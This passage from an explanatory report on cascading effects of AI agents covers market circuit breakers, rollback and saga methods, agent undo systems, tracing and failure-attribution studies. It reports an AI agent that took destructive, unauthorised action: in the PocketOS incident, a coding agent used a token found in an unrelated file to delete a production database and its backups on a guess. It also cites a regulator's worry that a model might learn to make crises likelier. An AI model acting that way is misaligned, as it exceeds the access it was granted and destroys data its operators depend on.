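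| Pre-trade limit | An order's price and size, and the total risk to the firm | Blocks the order before it reaches an exchange |

CME's stop logic deals most directly with chain reactions. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explain that CME's system pauses trading before waiting stop-loss orders go through if they would move the price beyond a set range, which was 6 points either way for the E-Mini. CME can predict this because it already holds the orders.

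The exchanges first proposed pausing trading in an S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved by more than 10% in five minutes, as the SEC explained after the crash. These pauses were later replaced by price bands, which have the advantage of letting trading continue at prices inside them.

Pre-trade limits act earlier, before orders reach the exchange. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that appear to be mistakes or that exceed set credit or capital limits. The chief executive must also certify the controls every year. The rule already applied to Knight when it failed. According to the SEC, Knight had checks at earlier points in its software, but not enough after the part that multiplied the orders. A simple comparison of orders going in and coming out could have caught the problem.

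Halts can also cause trouble. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide system that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. It closed the market twice in its first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the system. One common explanation is that investors hurried to sell before a closure could trap them, and they had good reason to, because only two percentage points separated the pause from the closure.

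### Which trades stood?

After the Flash Crash, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, cancelled all share trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% above or below the share's 2:40 price. The cancellations covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. About 70% of those securities were exchange-traded funds, baskets of investments that trade like shares, according to preliminary findings by the CFTC and SEC.

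An investor who had sold at 59% below the earlier price therefore couldn't get the trade cancelled. The rule was clear and easy to apply, but it didn't cancel every trade that the crash had distorted. More than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

The possibility of cancellation may also have made the crash worse. Firms gave investigators several reasons for hesitating to trade, including the fear that one side of a pair of trades would be cancelled. For example, a firm might buy a falling share and sell a matching future to protect itself. If the exchange then cancelled the share purchase, the firm would still have the future and be exposed to the risk it had tried to avoid.

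In Knight's case, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight had to accept most of its other unintended trades.

### Why an exchange can stop everything

CME could stop E-Mini trading for five seconds because every E-Mini order passed through its system, which kept one order list and one clock, and because it had the authority to pause all traders at once. It could also easily detect trouble from a sharp fall in price, without knowing why each trader was selling.

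Markets also benefit from the delay between a trade and its settlement. In 2010, buyers and sellers of American shares normally exchanged the money and shares three days after a trade, so the exchanges could cancel trades that evening, before the final transfer.

Shares were harder to control than E-Minis because many exchanges and private venues traded them at the same time. The Flash Crash investigators assembled the E-Mini records in a few weeks but needed three months for the share records, which came in different formats. According to Berman, market experts also warned the investigators that a reconstruction accurate to the millisecond was impossible. A trading pause across all these venues required common rules, which regulators could make the venues adopt.

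Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI agents. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may agree on rules for a shared system, or agents may meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole. The US stock market resembles the second case. The chain from Grok to Bankrbot is closer to the third, although X could have blocked either account.

Email has no operator that could pause all messages for five seconds, and no common measure, such as a price, that would show when to pause them. In the resolved-ticket example, the company can pause its own half of the loop, but it can't stop the customer's server from sending replies or take back an email that has already arrived.

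### When the traders are language models

Experiments with language-model traders give some reason to expect calmer markets. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated classic experiments on herding with language models in place of people. Each trader had its own information about an asset and could see what others had done. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than people had. But when told explicitly to maximise profit, they could be led to follow the crowd when that was the best strategy.

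Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested language models in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, using a type of laboratory market in which people often push an asset's price far above its known value and then cause a crash. The models mostly kept the price close to that value, and their strategies varied less than people's did.

Similarity between models could explain both findings. When the instructions contain enough information to work out the right price, it helps if every trader works it out the same way. In a real crisis the right price is unknown, and similar models may all make the same mistake.

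Suppose 100 traders each estimate a share's value and are typically wrong by $10. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out and the average estimate is typically wrong by about $1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about $7, and adding more traders who use the same model barely reduces that error.

Instructions can also make traders similar. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market in which language models acted as value investors, trend followers or market makers, who offer to both buy and sell. The models kept to their assigned strategies, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. He warns that similar prompts could lead to correlated trading. Agents that share a model but have different instructions might therefore be less alike than agents that share instructions but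 run on different models, though his experiment doesn't measure whether the model or the instructions matter more.

Financial authorities worry mainly that AI systems could act alike. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (2025) accepts that AI could make markets more efficient. But it warns that firms using similar models could take similar positions and then act alike in a crisis, making price swings larger. It also says a model could learn to profit from crises and act to make them more likely.

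The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, gave a similar warning in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its concern covered common data as well as common models, since different models may react alike to the same faulty data. In a 2025 follow-up on monitoring AI adoption, the Board said authorities' efforts to track these risks were still at an early stage. That makes it hard to know how similar firms' trading models already are.

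The International Monetary Fund's October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* examined trading data from exchange-traded funds that use AI. These funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while ordinary actively managed share funds took more than a year. Some of the AI funds also traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020. The data show faster trading, but they don't show that language models caused herding, because the funds used older kinds of AI and many human investors also traded more that month.

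The laboratory results are probably better evidence about how individual models decide than about how a whole market would behave. The experiments had few traders, simple assets and no risk managers who could force a sale. In the Flash Crash, many firms stopped trading because of position limits, loss limits and doubts about their data. An AI trader that correctly judged Procter & Gamble to be underpriced at 23% below its earlier price might still have been unable to buy if its owner's loss limit had switched it off.

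## Why does undoing the first step not undo the rest?

Suppose the company in the resolved-ticket example decides that the first agent closed the ticket too soon, and a member of staff reopens it. This only changes the ticket's status back to "open". By then the customer may have read the notice, and the second agent has answered the new ticket. A single status change was enough to trigger the notice, and nothing later in the chain checks whether the ticket is still resolved.

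How much the company can withdraw depends on how soon it notices. An output's commit point is the moment after which the sender can no longer withdraw it without anyone else's help. The timings in the table below are invented. The help desk holds outgoing email for ten seconds, the customer's server replies within twenty seconds, and the second agent writes its answer a few seconds later.

| Effect | After one second | After one minute | After one day |
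|---|---|---|---|
| Status "resolved" | Staff can change it back | Staff can change it back | Staff can change it back, but yesterday's report still counts the ticket as resolved |
| Notice to the customer | Still in the queue, so the company can cancel it | Delivered | Delivered, and perhaps read or forwarded |
| Automatic reply | Doesn't exist yet | Received | Received |
| Second ticket | Doesn't exist yet | Staff can close it | Staff can close it |
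| Second agent's answer | Doesn't exist yet | Delivered | Delivered, and perhaps read or forwarded |

Cancelling one email in the first ten seconds prevents everything below it in the table. After a minute, the company can tidy up its own two tickets but can't take back any of the emails. Reopening the ticket within ten seconds may not stop the notice unless the help desk checks the status again before releasing it.

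### When one rollback forces another

Database designers met a version of this problem long before AI agents. A database transaction is a group of changes that the database either keeps in full (a commit) or discards in full (an abort). Trouble starts when one transaction reads another's unfinished work. Suppose transaction A marks 50 tickets as resolved, transaction B counts the resolved tickets before A has finished, and transaction C uses B's count to calculate a bonus for the support staff. If A then aborts, B has counted 50 tickets that were never resolved, so B has to abort too, and then C:

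A changes the tickets → B reads A's change → C reads B's result

A aborts → B must abort → C must abort

This is a cascading abort. It works only while B and C are unfinished. If C has already committed and the company has paid the bonus, the database has no correct way to undo the changes. Many databases avoid the problem by making B wait for A to finish, or by showing B the old values until then.

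Neither precaution helps with the resolved ticket, because the help desk commits the status change immediately. The notification rule reads a finished, valid value. When somebody reopens the ticket, the database records a second valid change, which does not undo anything that followed from the first.

Programs that exchange messages have a similar problem. Such programs often save their state from time to time so that they can return to it after a failure. Suppose two programs, A and B, run like this:

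- 9:00: A and B start.
- 9:10: B sends A a message.
- 9:20: A saves its state.
- 9:30: A sends B a message.
- 9:40: B saves its state.
- 10:00: A fails.

A returns to its saved state from 9:20. In that state it hasn't yet sent the 9:30 message, but B's saved state from 9:40 includes having received it. B therefore has to go back further, to its start at 9:00. Now B hasn't sent the 9:10 message, which A's saved state includes, so A has to go back to 9:00 as well:

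A returns to 9:20 → B returns to 9:00 → A returns to 9:00

Both programs lose all their work even though they saved it. The computer scientist Brian Randell described this "domino effect" in 1975. Programs can avoid it by saving their states at coordinated times, or by logging messages to replay after a failure. Both remedies require some cooperation between the programs, which a help desk can arrange with its own billing system but not with every customer's mail server.

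The AI Village agents that searched for an invented mailing list were in much the same position. If someone had restored one agent's notes to an earlier version, the other three would probably have told it about the list again.

### Output that has to wait

Rolling back is impossible when the message has gone to a person or to a system that doesn't take part in the recovery. A cash machine can't roll back the banknotes it has paid out. The bank's system must therefore record the withdrawal safely before the machine releases the money, so that no later crash can return the account to a state in which the withdrawal never happened:

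Do the work → save the result safely → release the output

Researchers call this the output commit problem, and Elnozahy, Alvisi, Wang and Johnson covered it in a 2002 survey of rollback methods. The rule prevents a mismatch between the sender's saved state and what it has sent, but it doesn't check whether the message should have been sent. In the resolved-ticket example, the help desk could store the new status on three separate disks before emailing the customer, and the email would still set off the same chain.

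A deliberate delay can protect against bad decisions too, because it moves the commit point later. Suppose staff catch half of all wrong notices within ten minutes, half of the remainder in the next ten minutes, and so on. Holding every notice for one minute would stop about 7% of the wrong ones, ten minutes would stop half, and an hour would stop about 98%. But with an hour's hold, customers whose notices were correct would also wait an hour for them. The hold also achieves nothing if nobody checks the notices during that time, which is quite likely at a company that bought an agent so that staff wouldn't have to.

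The best place for a hold is before the first output that leaves the company, because everything after it depends on that output. A ten-minute hold at each of four steps would slow the chain by 40 minutes, and the later holds would protect only against mistakes that arise later.

### Compensation and its side effects

Once an output is past its commit point, it can only be compensated for, with a new action that offsets the earlier one. A refund compensates for a charge, and a correction notice compensates for a wrong email. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem built a method around this idea called a saga, which splits a long job into steps that each commit separately and pairs every step with a compensation.

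Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted sagas for teams of AI agents. They write a full saga as

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, Cₙ, …, C₂, C₁

where each T is a step and each C is its compensation. If step Tⱼ fails, the system carries out Cⱼ₋₁ and then works backwards to C₁. In one of their examples, agents book a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the agents cancel the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight. They can also keep the parts that still work and replan the rest.

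Cancelling the traveller's bookings doesn't put everything back as it was. The airline may keep a cancellation fee. Another guest may have found the Berlin hotel full and booked elsewhere, and cancelling the traveller's room won't bring that guest back.

A compensation is also an event, so it can start other software. Suppose the first agent's job in the resolved-ticket example is a saga in three steps:

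1. T₁: The agent attaches the invoice to the ticket.
2. T₂: The agent sets the status to "resolved". The help desk emails the customer a notice with a link to the invoice.
3. T₃: The agent records the request in the billing system. This fails.
4. C₂: The agent sets the status back to "open". Another rule emails the customer that the ticket is open again.
5. C₁: The agent removes the invoice. The link in the first email stops working.

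The customer now has two contradictory emails and a dead link, even though the saga's log shows that the agent has undone everything. If the mailbox answers every message, the company also has two new tickets, one from the original step and one from its compensation. Leaving the failed billing entry alone might have been better. If an undo has the same branching ratio as the original action, meaning it causes as many further events on average, then undoing a step doubles the expected number of events.

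Chang and Geng's tests don't cover this problem. In March 2025 they compared SagaLLM with four language models on scheduling puzzles, such as getting wedding guests to a photo session by 3 p.m. They report that only SagaLLM correctly handled a traffic alert partway through, although they also call the plan from OpenAI's o1 feasible. They compared individual schedules rather than success rates, and no agent booked or cancelled anything with a real company.

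In one of the failures, DeepSeek R1 reacted to the 1 p.m. alert by sending a driver to the airport, even though the driver had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original schedule. The model had replanned a step that was already complete. SagaLLM keeps a log of completed actions that later plans can't alter, and any agent that has to compensate for earlier actions needs at least such a log.

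### Undo for agents

In a 2024 proposal called GoEX, Patil and colleagues argued for letting people review what an agent has done and undo it if necessary. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, or about 6%. According to the survey, outside effects such as payments and messages often can't literally be undone because the agent doesn't own them. Restarting an agent can even repeat these effects if it replays steps it has already carried out.

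Undo is much easier for files that the agent owns. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that stages an agent's effects and can abort them as a group. In 15 trials with scripted failures, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds. The test then compared the file system with its earlier state. That is a sensible way to check file changes, but it wouldn't reveal an email the agent had already sent. On 45 risky workflows, rejecting dangerous transactions also cut the average time per task from 25.55 to 23.64 seconds, because the agent stopped before the later steps.

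Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, applied undo to agents that repair cloud services. This is the kind of agent that Hochstein expects to make outages worse, and STRATUS has a rule against exactly that. Before a repair, the system saves the current state and calculates how serious the fault is:

μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of trouble counts. The repair agent then carries out up to 20 commands. If μ ends no higher than it started, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise an undo agent works backwards through a stack of recorded states. In one example, the repair agent shuts a service down, installs a bad version and restarts it, which raises μ from 15 to 24 and then to 30. The undo agent then restores the state where μ was 15, and the repair agent can try something else.

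The guarantee depends on undoing changes exactly and on only one agent making changes at a time. STRATUS refuses irreversible actions or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when a change involves interacting with outside systems.

The STRATUS paper also treats the intermediate states of a repair as hidden, which is true for the other agents in STRATUS but not for customers. While the service in the example is shut down, customers' requests fail, and their programs may retry or alert somebody. Restoring the old version doesn't withdraw any alerts already sent.

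On two sets of test problems, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. That supports the idea that an agent can try more fixes if it can undo the ones that fail, though the tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, which are all old models now. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud reliability, reports production use of several other operations agents but only benchmark results for STRATUS.

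### Holding an agent's output

*Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes that an agent's intermediate effects should spread only after a validation step, with rollback or compensation if validation fails. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built and tested a system on similar lines. Atomix sits between the agent and its tools and treats each tool call according to its type:

| Type of effect | Example | During the job | If the job fails |
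|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A hotel booking | Atomix carries it out immediately | Atomix compensates for it |
| Bufferable | A local file | Atomix stores it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | An email | Atomix holds the call | Atomix never makes the call |

The agent receives a message that its email is in the queue and carries on. When the job is complete, Atomix closes the list of everything the job read or changed. It then checks whether earlier jobs involving the same records have finished. Each job T has a number e(T) for its place in the order, and each record r has a counter, frontier(r), which shows how far earlier work on that record has got. The job can commit only when

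frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every record r on the list

Atomix helps prevent the cascading aborts described above because no job becomes final while it depends on another job's unfinished work. If an earlier job changes a record that a waiting job has already read, the waiting job aborts and tries again. In one test, four agents worked on the same simulated orders, so one might cancel an order while another changed its address. Ordinary tool calls produced about five conflicts per run, while Atomix produced none in 100 runs.

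The most relevant test for cascades involved email. Mohammadi and colleagues made jobs fail in five different ways and counted how often an email went out that the failed job should never have sent:

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls | 500 |
| Saga with compensations | 400 |
| Return to a saved state and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with email labelled as the wrong type | 300 |

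All the methods also delivered the 500 emails they were supposed to send. The saga did badly because no compensation can unsend an email. Two other methods also reached zero, but both needed special code for the email tool. The last row matters most for anyone who wants to use such a system, because a single wrong label removed most of the protection.

Atomix also helped with failures in general, though less clearly. When Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail in simulated shop support, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) cleanly, while most of the other methods finished 0% to 7%. Returning to a saved state and replaying from there did about as well, finishing 16 of 30. The researchers wrote their own versions of the competing methods. They describe the failure rates as a stress test, not an estimate of how often real tools fail.

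In the resolved-ticket example, the result depends on how a developer labels the status change. "Reversible" would be a natural choice, since staff can change the status back. Atomix would then carry out the change immediately, and the help desk would send its notice before the agent had finished. Atomix couldn't hold that notice, because the help desk sends it without going through Atomix. Mohammadi and colleagues accept that outsiders can see a reversible effect before the job commits, and compensation can't change what they have already seen.

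A more careful developer would label the status change "irreversible" because of the notice that follows. Atomix would then hold the change until the end of the job, which helps if the agent discovers by then that it attached the wrong invoice. Holding the change doesn't help in the original example, because no step fails, so the job would commit and the chain would start a little later. Atomix lets a company add its own check before the commit, but somebody has to write one that detects an unwanted chain.

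### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database and, apparently, its backups with a single request. PocketOS makes software that rental firms, mainly in car rental, use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the company kept its data with the cloud provider Railway.

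According to Crane's post on X, as quoted in Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, the agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a problem with its login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system, but LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue!* reports that the test and live systems shared the volume.

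The deletion took nine seconds. Crane wrote that Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume. Railway's guide warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and recommends separate exports for this case. It also says that restoring a backup removes any newer ones, so even a successful restore has a side effect.

Whether a deletion could be undone depended on how it was requested. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately, with no undo. The API had always worked this way for programs, and it treated the agent's request like any other program's.

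Rental firms lost access to recent reservations and customer records, according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*. Crane put the loss at three months of reservation data. PocketOS restored an incomplete backup and helped its customers rebuild bookings from calendars, emails and records from the payment company Stripe, which had survived because they were on other companies' systems. Emails that can't be recalled make a mistake harder to undo, but here they helped with the recovery.

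Railway then recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored it within 30 minutes of stepping in. But Crane had also written that he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and that more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS spent most of the outage waiting to find out whether Railway could and would restore its data.

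Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. He also writes that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable, which suggests that they may not have been completely gone. He doesn't say which copy the recovered data came from, but PocketOS couldn't have reached either one on its own.

PocketOS could not have counted on Railway's help either. When another customer, persone950, asked on Railway's support forum for help with a database deleted by mistake (*Database Recovery*), the company's support bot replied that Railway doesn't recover data lost through users' own actions. The bot's first answer may not have been the company's final one, but PocketOS had the advantage of a post with millions of views, and it got half an hour of the chief executive's attention.

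Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and to the backups. This would have made the same mistake a minor problem if somebody had noticed within two days. The incident was hardly a cascade, since nearly everything happened inside one provider's system. That also made it easier to reverse than most cascades, because one company held all the missing data.

### Effects that reach another organisation

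Reid and colleagues advise organisations to work out where their "unilateral reach" ends. An organisation's reach for undoing actions ends where somebody else controls the record. The company can edit its own tickets, but it has no permission to delete a message from a customer's mailbox.

The other organisation may also have good reasons to refuse. The law may require it to keep payment records, or it may have already shipped an order. It may not know that it took part in a chain. Some recipients are hostile. Most of the Bankrbot payment came back only because the attacker returned it. After the Flash Crash, by contrast, exchanges could cancel the worst trades because their rules gave them the authority.

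Each extra organisation whose help is needed makes a full reversal less likely. If undoing a chain requires four organisations and each has an 80% chance of helping, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, assuming their decisions are independent. A partial reversal may be worse than none. For example, a supplier might cancel a delivery while the bank refuses to return the payment.

Organisations could avoid such half-finished results by committing their changes together. In two-phase commit, a coordinator first asks every participant to prepare a change and guarantee that it can carry it out. The coordinator tells them to go ahead only if all of them do. Chang and Geng chose sagas over this method because it needs more coordination and can leave agents stuck waiting for an answer. Mohammadi and colleagues add that ordinary web APIs and mail servers don't support two-phase commit.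 If Atomix is holding two emails and sends the first but the second keeps failing, it can only record which email was sent.

*NaSh* (2025) proposes a more modest form of cooperation. Every service would offer an "undo" request alongside each ordinary one, where possible, and state the deadline for using it. A service that relies on others would pass on the earliest deadline among them. If the help desk could undo a message for 60 seconds but its mail provider only for 10, the agent would be given a deadline of 10 seconds. A service could also declare that it offers no undo, and an agent could ask a person before using it.

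Including an undo request and its deadline in each service's answer would work best if each service waited for the next one before answering. Triggers usually don't work that way. The help desk confirms the status change to the agent before it emails the customer, so its answer can't include a deadline from the customer's mail server. That server also has no undo request for its automatic reply, and the help desk has already opened a ticket in response to that reply.

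## Can an effect be traced back to the agent that started it?

The company has to find out where the chain began before it can ask anyone to undo an effect, or change the rule behind it. In the resolved-ticket example, staff might notice the second ticket first, and that ticket has no reference to the first agent or the invoice.

Programmers have a standard way to follow a request through many services. It works well inside one company, but much less well once a chain passes through email, free text or someone else's system. Even a complete record may not show which step went wrong.

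### How a trace works

A trace is a record that links the events in one chain by a shared identifier. The first program creates a long random number, the trace ID, and sends it with its request. Every service that receives the request copies the trace ID into its own requests to other services. Each service also saves a log entry, called a span, containing the trace ID, the time and the step that called it. Someone can later collect the spans with the same trace ID and arrange them in a tree.

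This works across different companies' products only if they all put the identifier in the same place. Developers could already trace their own services but not the managed services, load balancers and network hardware that they didn't control, as Google (2019) explained when it described its part in creating a common format. The result was Trace Context, a standard from the web standards body W3C. It puts the identifiers in a header, a line of data sent with a web request. Dapr's *W3C trace context overview*, from the manual of a toolkit for connecting services, gives this example:

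traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | Version of the format |
| Trace ID | 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c | The whole chain |
| Parent ID | b7ad6b7169203331 | The step that sent this request |
| Flags | 01 | The sender may have recorded this request |

The trace ID stays the same along the whole chain, while the parent ID changes at each hop, according to http.dev. The trace ID has 32 hexadecimal digits, enough that two chains will practically never get the same one by accident. Neither ID may be all zeros, according to *Otel.Propagator.TextMap.TraceContext*, the documentation of a library that reads and writes the header. W3C's *Trace Context Level 3*, a draft of the next edition, keeps the same four fields.

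The flags matter because busy services keep only a sample of their traces. If four services each kept a random 10% of requests, only one chain in 10,000 would have a complete record. With the flag, the first service can choose which chains to keep and the others can follow its choice, so about one chain in ten is recorded completely.

Agents can use the same system. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording traces, has published conventions for naming an agent's runs and tool calls, with fields for the agent's ID and the conversation. These conventions were still under development in early 2026. Messages in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to call tools, have a metadata field that can hold a trace ID. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to hand each other tasks, usually runs over ordinary web requests and can use the header above. A2A also has its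 own identifiers for a task and for the wider conversation.

The protocols don't require the software behind a tool to pass the identifier on. An MCP server can receive a trace ID and then call the help desk system without it. The protocols can therefore carry an identifier as far as the tool, but most of a cascade happens in the systems that the tool triggers.

### Where the resolved ticket loses its identifier

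Suppose the company has set up tracing properly. The chain would then run like this:

1. The first agent's request to change the status carries a trace ID, T1, and the help desk saves it.
2. The status change triggers the notification rule. A ticket has no web header, so the help desk has to store T1 with the event and copy it to the rule's run. Suppose it does.
3. The help desk sends the email. It could add T1 as an extra line in the email's own header, but the customer's mail server has no reason to copy that line into the automatic reply. T1 is lost here.
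4. The reply reaches the help desk with no trace ID. Dapr creates a new one in such cases, and a help desk that does the same would create T2.
5. The second agent answers the new ticket under T2.

The company has two traces that each look complete, but no record that connects them. Anyone who looks at T2 would conclude that the customer started the chain.

An older email mechanism can repair this break. An email normally has its own message ID, and a 2004 internet standard recommends that an automatic reply include the ID of the message it answers. If the help desk stored that ID next to T1, it can join the two traces without the customer's help. Some mail servers don't follow the recommendation, in which case the company can compare addresses and times. But if a customer had three tickets closed that morning, there would be three possible matches.

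Other breaks in the trail are harder to repair. An agent that reads one message and writes another passes on the meaning but not the header, and a model asked to copy a 55-character code into its text may miscopy it. A person who pastes a customer's email into an office chat also loses the identifier. Public posts can lack it too, and in the Bankrbot case investigators had to rely on the posts themselves and the blockchain.

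Batch jobs have the opposite problem of too many identifiers. A nightly report on 400 closed tickets depends on up to 400 traces, but the trace header can identify only one parent. OpenTelemetry lets a span link to several others, but 400 links don't help much in finding out why the report's total is wrong.

Another company may also start a new trace when a request arrives from outside, which the W3C standard permits. Even if it keeps the original ID, its log entries stay in its own systems, so the first company can use the ID to ask for the right entries but can't look them up itself.

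### Being in the same chain is not being the cause

A shared trace ID shows that two events belong to the same chain, and the parent ID shows which step sent a request. Neither ID shows whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one.

Suppose the status change triggers both a notification and a questionnaire, and the customer's mailbox replies only to the first email it gets from each sender. The trace leads from the notification to the automatic reply and then to the second ticket. But if the company had switched off the notification, the mailbox would have replied to the questionnaire instead, and the second ticket would still have been created. Removing the status change would have prevented the ticket, because both emails depended on it.

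Finding a cause therefore requires a comparison with something that didn't happen. A trace narrows down which comparisons to make.

Reid and colleagues list three ways causal attribution can fail. The record may be incomplete or scattered, as in the two halves of the resolved-ticket chain. The record may be complete but the decisive step hard to identify, for example when a planning agent made a doubtful assumption and three later agents could each have questioned it. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. The resolved-ticket chain also fits this third case, since every rule did what its owner wanted.

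They recommend logging each agent's actions, messages, state changes and intermediate outputs, and what a receiving agent inferred from a message. Where no single step was decisive, they argue that only the participants as a group can be held responsible. A company can still decide beforehand who will deal with the consequences, for instance by making one manager responsible for everything that follows a "resolved" status.

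Reid and colleagues say the first two problems call for better record-keeping. They are plainly right about the first, but the research on teams of agents suggests that a good record is only part of the solution to the second.

### The Who&When study

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test of causal attribution, a dataset called Who&When. It contains 184 failed attempts by 127 teams of agents to answer real-world questions. An algorithm designed the teams behind 126 of the failures. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team whose logs could be more than 100 steps long.

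Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error by a comparison of the kind described above. For agent i acting at step t,

Δ(i, t) = 1 if the run failed, and correcting that one action would have made it succeed; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs, which took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled these through discussion.

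The researchers then gave the logs to language models, mainly GPT-4o, in three ways. The model could read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, or repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the error. The figures below average the results with and without the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Right agent, generated teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, generated teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
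|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53% | 54% | 13% | 4% |
| One step at a time | 31% | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| Repeated halving | 37% | 44% | 20% | 7% |
| Random guess | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |

Across both groups, the most accurate method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and a different method was the most accurate for identifying the step, at 14.2%. For the generated teams, whose logs had at most ten steps, the best method was only slightly better than guessing the step at random. For the longest Magentic-One logs, all three methods scored close to zero.

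The results are more useful for less exact questions. Reading the whole log at once located the error to within five steps in 43% of the Magentic-One failures. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault across those logs. Such a tally could help a company decide which agent to fix first, even though it couldn't trust the answer for any one failure.

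### Later results

Newer methods find the right step about three times as often:

| Study | Model that judged the logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* | GPT-4o | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | Qwen3.5-plus | 72.3% | 50.0% |
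| Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA* | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The 2025 figures weight the two groups of logs equally, while the others weight every failure equally. Luo and colleagues, unlike Liao and colleagues, also gave their model the correct answer to the original question. A difference of two percentage points is only about four failures, so the order of the newer methods means little.

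Liao and colleagues' system starts from the wrong final answer and works backwards through the steps that supplied information for it. It then goes forwards again, marking where each error entered, spread or disappeared. It separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves up to four possible causes of the failure, and GPT-4o judges whether correcting each would have made the run succeed, without rerunning anything. The original study also used GPT-4o, so the improvement probably comes mostly from the method.

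*Cascade Failure Attribution* first trains a separate program on successful runs. That program picks out the 20% of steps in a failed run that look most unusual, and a language model reads only those steps and their neighbours. This suits errors that look unusual, but it would help less with the resolved ticket, where every step looks normal.

Luo and colleagues connect steps through handoffs and through recurring details, such as numbers and identifiers. This could also help to rejoin a chain after a trace ID has been lost, provided some detail survives, such as an invoice number. The automatic reply in the example doesn't contain an invoice number.

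Their tests also suggest that a newer model by itself helps with short logs but not with long ones. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the whole log at once, it found the right step in 40% of failures by the generated teams, compared with about 13% for GPT-4o in the original study. In the longer Magentic-One logs, it found the right step in only 2 of 58 failures, no better than GPT-4o. The same model found the right step in 17 of those 58 when given a prompt that guided its reasoning.

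Failures are still difficult to trace in long logs. On a separate set of 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps, the method by Luo and colleagues found the exact step in 22% to 24% of cases and came within five steps in 33% to 36%. It worked without the correct answers in that test, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

A fuller record makes failures easier to trace. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they read. They estimate that at least 21% of its failures can't be reliably attributed for this reason. In their own set of 220 failures, a model found the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases with the full record, compared with 17% when the inputs and system details were missing. Letting the model rerun parts of the task raised the 30% only to 33%.

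Better records nearly doubled the accuracy, but the model still missed the step more than two times out of three. The 44 failures in that set that came from a single coding agent were no easier. Although it was clear which agent had acted, the model used the full record and found the step where it went wrong only 30% of the time.
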